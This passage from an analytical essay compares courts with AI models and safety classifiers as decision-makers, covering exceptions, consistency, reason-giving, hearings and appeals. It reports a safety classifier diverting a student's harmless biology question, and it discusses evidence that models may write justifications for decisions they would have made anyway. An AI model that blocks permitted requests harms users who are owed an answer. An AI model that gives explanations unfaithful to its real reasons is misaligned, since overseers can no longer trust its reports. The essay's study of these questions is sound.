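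Even a model that balanced law and justice well would need permission to change a category. Companies do revise their categories, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology policy text. But a court can apply a new rule to the case that prompted it, and Donald MacPherson won his own case against Buick under the broader rule that the court made in it. When Anthropic narrowed its biology block in August 2026, a student whose question the classifier had diverted in June did not benefit unless she asked again.

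A defender of the company's approach could say that it is fairer to announce a new rule before applying it, since Buick had no warning of exactly how the court would treat its defective wheel. This is a good argument against judges creating new crimes, and Holmes's demand for fair warning in McBoyle reflects it. It is much weaker against an exception that only lets someone ask a harmless question.

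Institutions decide who may make an exception in the case at hand. A company could give that authority to a human reviewer, and a country could withhold it from judges. The habit of following either law or justice appears to be a feature of today's models, though the prompt and training clearly influence it.

### Courts are inconsistent, but so are models

This flexibility may look unattractive to someone whose case depends on which judge hears it. Klerman and Spamann found that judges were less predictable than expected even under seemingly clear rules. Nunes and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' answers varied less than people's, even though the researchers had set each model's randomness to match the variation among people as closely as they could. For the same story, people's ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the four models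 in the first experiment.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes a stronger claim for consistency. It compared criminal sentences and found that every model's sentences deviated less from the judges' average than the judges' own sentences did. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that the models' sentences are closer to any plausible one.

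Part of this argument is sound. Suppose three judges would give the same offender sentences of two, four and six years, an average of four. Whatever the right sentence is, the judges' average squared error equals the variance of their sentences plus the squared error of their average. If the right sentence is seven years, the judges' errors are five, three and one, and the average of their squares is 11.7. A model that always gave four years would have a squared error of 9.

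But a model can be close to the judges' average and still do worse than they do. A model that always gave three years would be one year from that average, while the judges differ from it by 1.3 years on average. Yet the model's squared error would be 16. Consistency helps only if the model isn't wrong in the same direction each time, and comparing it with the judges' average can't rule that out.

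NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged sexual assault cases more consistently than people. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that the models gave guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. Both were biased against white defendants, so the models' consistency did not make them fair. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the alleged victim had reported the assault sooner, whereas this timing had little effect on people's judgments.

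Models are also less stable than these figures suggest. Carissa Chen, then a fellow in a Harvard Law School programme, put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. A model could give a different answer to the same question a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also influenced answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected how it answered when asked whether a tomato is a vegetable.

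These findings are compatible with the low variation that Nunes and colleagues measured, because answers can be nearly the same each time a prompt is repeated but differ when the prompt or the model changes. In their study, changing the prompt did affect ratings, though not enough to remove the effects of wording and purpose. A small shift matters most when the answer is close to the boundary, as it often is in disputes that reach appeals courts. Chen found that models agreed reliably in clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle.

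Human and machine inconsistency also affect people differently. Suppose 60 of 100 judges would call an electric scooter a vehicle. Riders who did the same thing on the same day get different results, which is unfair, but lawyers will notice and a higher court can settle the question. If one model decides every case, all riders get the same answer, so the difficulty of the question may go unnoticed. After an update, they may all get the opposite answer.

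An operator could keep a system's answers from changing by continuing to use an old version, but it would also keep that version's faults. Courts face a similar choice when they consider overruling a precedent, though they do so openly. A company may change its system's answers without intending to.

### Reasons that bind later cases

A court gives reasons that later courts have to follow or distinguish, while a classifier's score of 0.83 comes without reasons. Language models have weakened this contrast because they can write reasons as readily as they produce a label. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, accepts that AI can sound like a judge but disputes that it can effectively take on a judge's role. Posner also thinks that models' opinions can be hard to tell from people's, but he doubts whether the stated reasons are the real motives.

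Katz and Zamir's results give some support to this doubt. Requiring reasons changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models may have written justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

Another possible explanation is that people think harder when they have to justify themselves, while a model may already take the same considerations into account without writing them down. In a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people gave a rule's wording more weight when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering than when they had to answer within four seconds. In the newer study by Nunes and colleagues, which reused those data, raising the reasoning effort of models made no detectable difference for most of them, though two gave more weight to the rule's purpose. If extra reasoning seldom changes a model's answer, then finding that a request for reasons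 doesn't change it either is weak evidence about whether those reasons are genuine.

A better test is to change the fact that the explanation relies on. If a model's explanation for rejecting a claim is that the claimant missed the deadline by a day, the tester can move the date so that the claim is on time and run the case again. If the decision stays the same, the missed deadline can't have been the whole reason. The war crimes experiment tested precedent in this way, and GPT-4o's decision depended on which outcome the precedent supported. Models are easier to examine than human judges in this respect, because a judge can rarely hear the same case twice without remembering the first hearing.

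It is also doubtful that judges' reasons produce their decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes human thinking as a black box and argues that legal theory has found no way to avoid reasoning constructed after the fact. Posner similarly describes a gap between how judges justify decisions and how they reach them. He adds that models learn from the official justifications, so they may reproduce the language of judging but not the rest of what judges do.

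A judge's stated reason can also be insincere, but it can still constrain people. Suppose a judge rules for a tenant out of sympathy but gives as her reason that a landlord must give 30 days' written notice. The next tenant may be unpleasant, but his landlord must also give 30 days' notice, because later courts apply what the judge wrote regardless of her motive.

If a chatbot tells one user that it can answer because her question concerns published research, another user usually can't insist on the same treatment. A company could change this by storing the chatbot's explanations and requiring later decisions to follow them or identify a relevant difference. Models seem capable of doing this, given how closely GPT-4o followed precedent, although Katz and Zamir found that adding precedents had little effect on the models they tested. That may be because those models already followed the legal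 rule very strictly.

So the institution makes reasons binding. How faithfully a model's explanation reflects its decision depends instead on the technology, and researchers can at least test this.

### A hearing before the decision

Courts generally have to let people present their case before deciding against them. Suttle and Lillis (2026) give two reasons for this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*: a hearing treats the parties fairly, and a decision-maker who has heard both sides is more likely to get the answer right. A hearing serves neither purpose if nothing the person says could change the outcome.

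A safety classifier typically acts on a request before the user knows that anything is in dispute. A chatbot user can explain herself beforehand, but she doesn't know which explanation would be relevant. If she tries again afterwards, the classifier may treat the second attempt as a sign of evasion.

Courts don't always hear people before deciding either. A judge can approve a search warrant without telling the suspect, since a warning would give him time to hide the evidence. For a decision as minor as diverting one question to a weaker model, a hearing would burden everyone more than the mistake would. The case for a hearing is much stronger before a company closes an account that someone needs for work. So the comparison supports matching the procedure to the stakes, rather than giving every blocked user a hearing.

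A more serious obstacle is that anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher. People can lie in court too, but they risk punishment for perjury, and an opponent has the motive and opportunity to expose the lie. A classifier receives only one side's account and has no way to question it. Better language skills alone would not solve this problem, but Anthropic's verification of life scientists partly does, because someone checks the claim before the system relies on it.

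The technology does matter once there are two sides to hear. A good judge has to be open to persuasion without simply agreeing with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis tested how models handle this tension. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which indicated that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Models of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides, and other models decided the cases.

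The method is to change the advocates while keeping the case the same. If a model rules for a tenant 90% of the time when she has the stronger advocate and 20% of the time when the landlord does, the outcome depends far more on the advocate than on the law. If it rules for her 55% of the time in both situations, the arguments make no difference. A court should want neither result, but there is no obvious correct figure between them, because these cases have no agreed answer.

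Suttle and Lillis also varied the order of the arguments and tried to separate their legal content from their style. Those comparisons are easier to judge, because a decision should depend on the strength of the legal points rather than on who spoke last. Chen's finding about the colour red is a warning, since a decision-maker that changes its answer after an irrelevant remark can be persuaded for the wrong reasons.

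Good advocates can sway human judges too, which is why rich litigants pay for them. To find out whether models are easier to sway, researchers would have to put the same case to human judges with the advocates swapped. If models are easier to sway, a right to be heard could make their decisions less fair, because the side with the most effective wording would win.

### Correcting a mistake

Someone who loses in court usually knows where to appeal, by when, and what the higher court can do, whereas a chatbot user whose request is blocked may have only a feedback button. European rights against automated decisions narrow this gap for decisions with serious effects, but most blocked requests have much less serious effects.

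An operator can correct errors much faster than an appeal can, and for many more people. Anthropic's August update took several weeks and helped users who had never complained. An appeal can take years and costs money, so many people with good grounds never bring one. Someone who only wants fewer errors may reasonably prefer the operator's method.

But Anthropic could have decided not to act, and no biologist could have forced it to. An appeal gives one person the power to demand an answer from someone other than the original decision-maker. It can also help others, because lower courts have to follow the higher court's reasons. The two methods fix different problems, and an operator could offer both.

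Meta, which owns Facebook, has shown that a company can build a route of appeal around automated moderation. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews some of Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. The Board publishes its reasons, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts. However, the Board hears only a tiny share of the cases users send it, and it depends on Meta for its existence.

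An appeal may correct few errors if the reviewer is a copy of the model that made them. Suppose a model acting as a lower court gets ten of every 100 cases wrong. If an independent reviewer catches 90% of these errors, one remains. Another copy of the same model with the same instructions may repeat all ten. Human judges aren't fully independent either, because they share training and prejudices, but a model's copies are far more alike than any two judges. Using a model from a different company as the reviewer should help, though perhaps less if both models learned from the same legal texts.

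Posner's objection to machine judges concerns the closest cases. In his lecture, he compared deciding them to flipping a coin and said he wanted a person to do it "so we can argue about it". That is partly a preference about whom to hold responsible, and neither better software nor a human judge who merely signed what a model had written would satisfy it.
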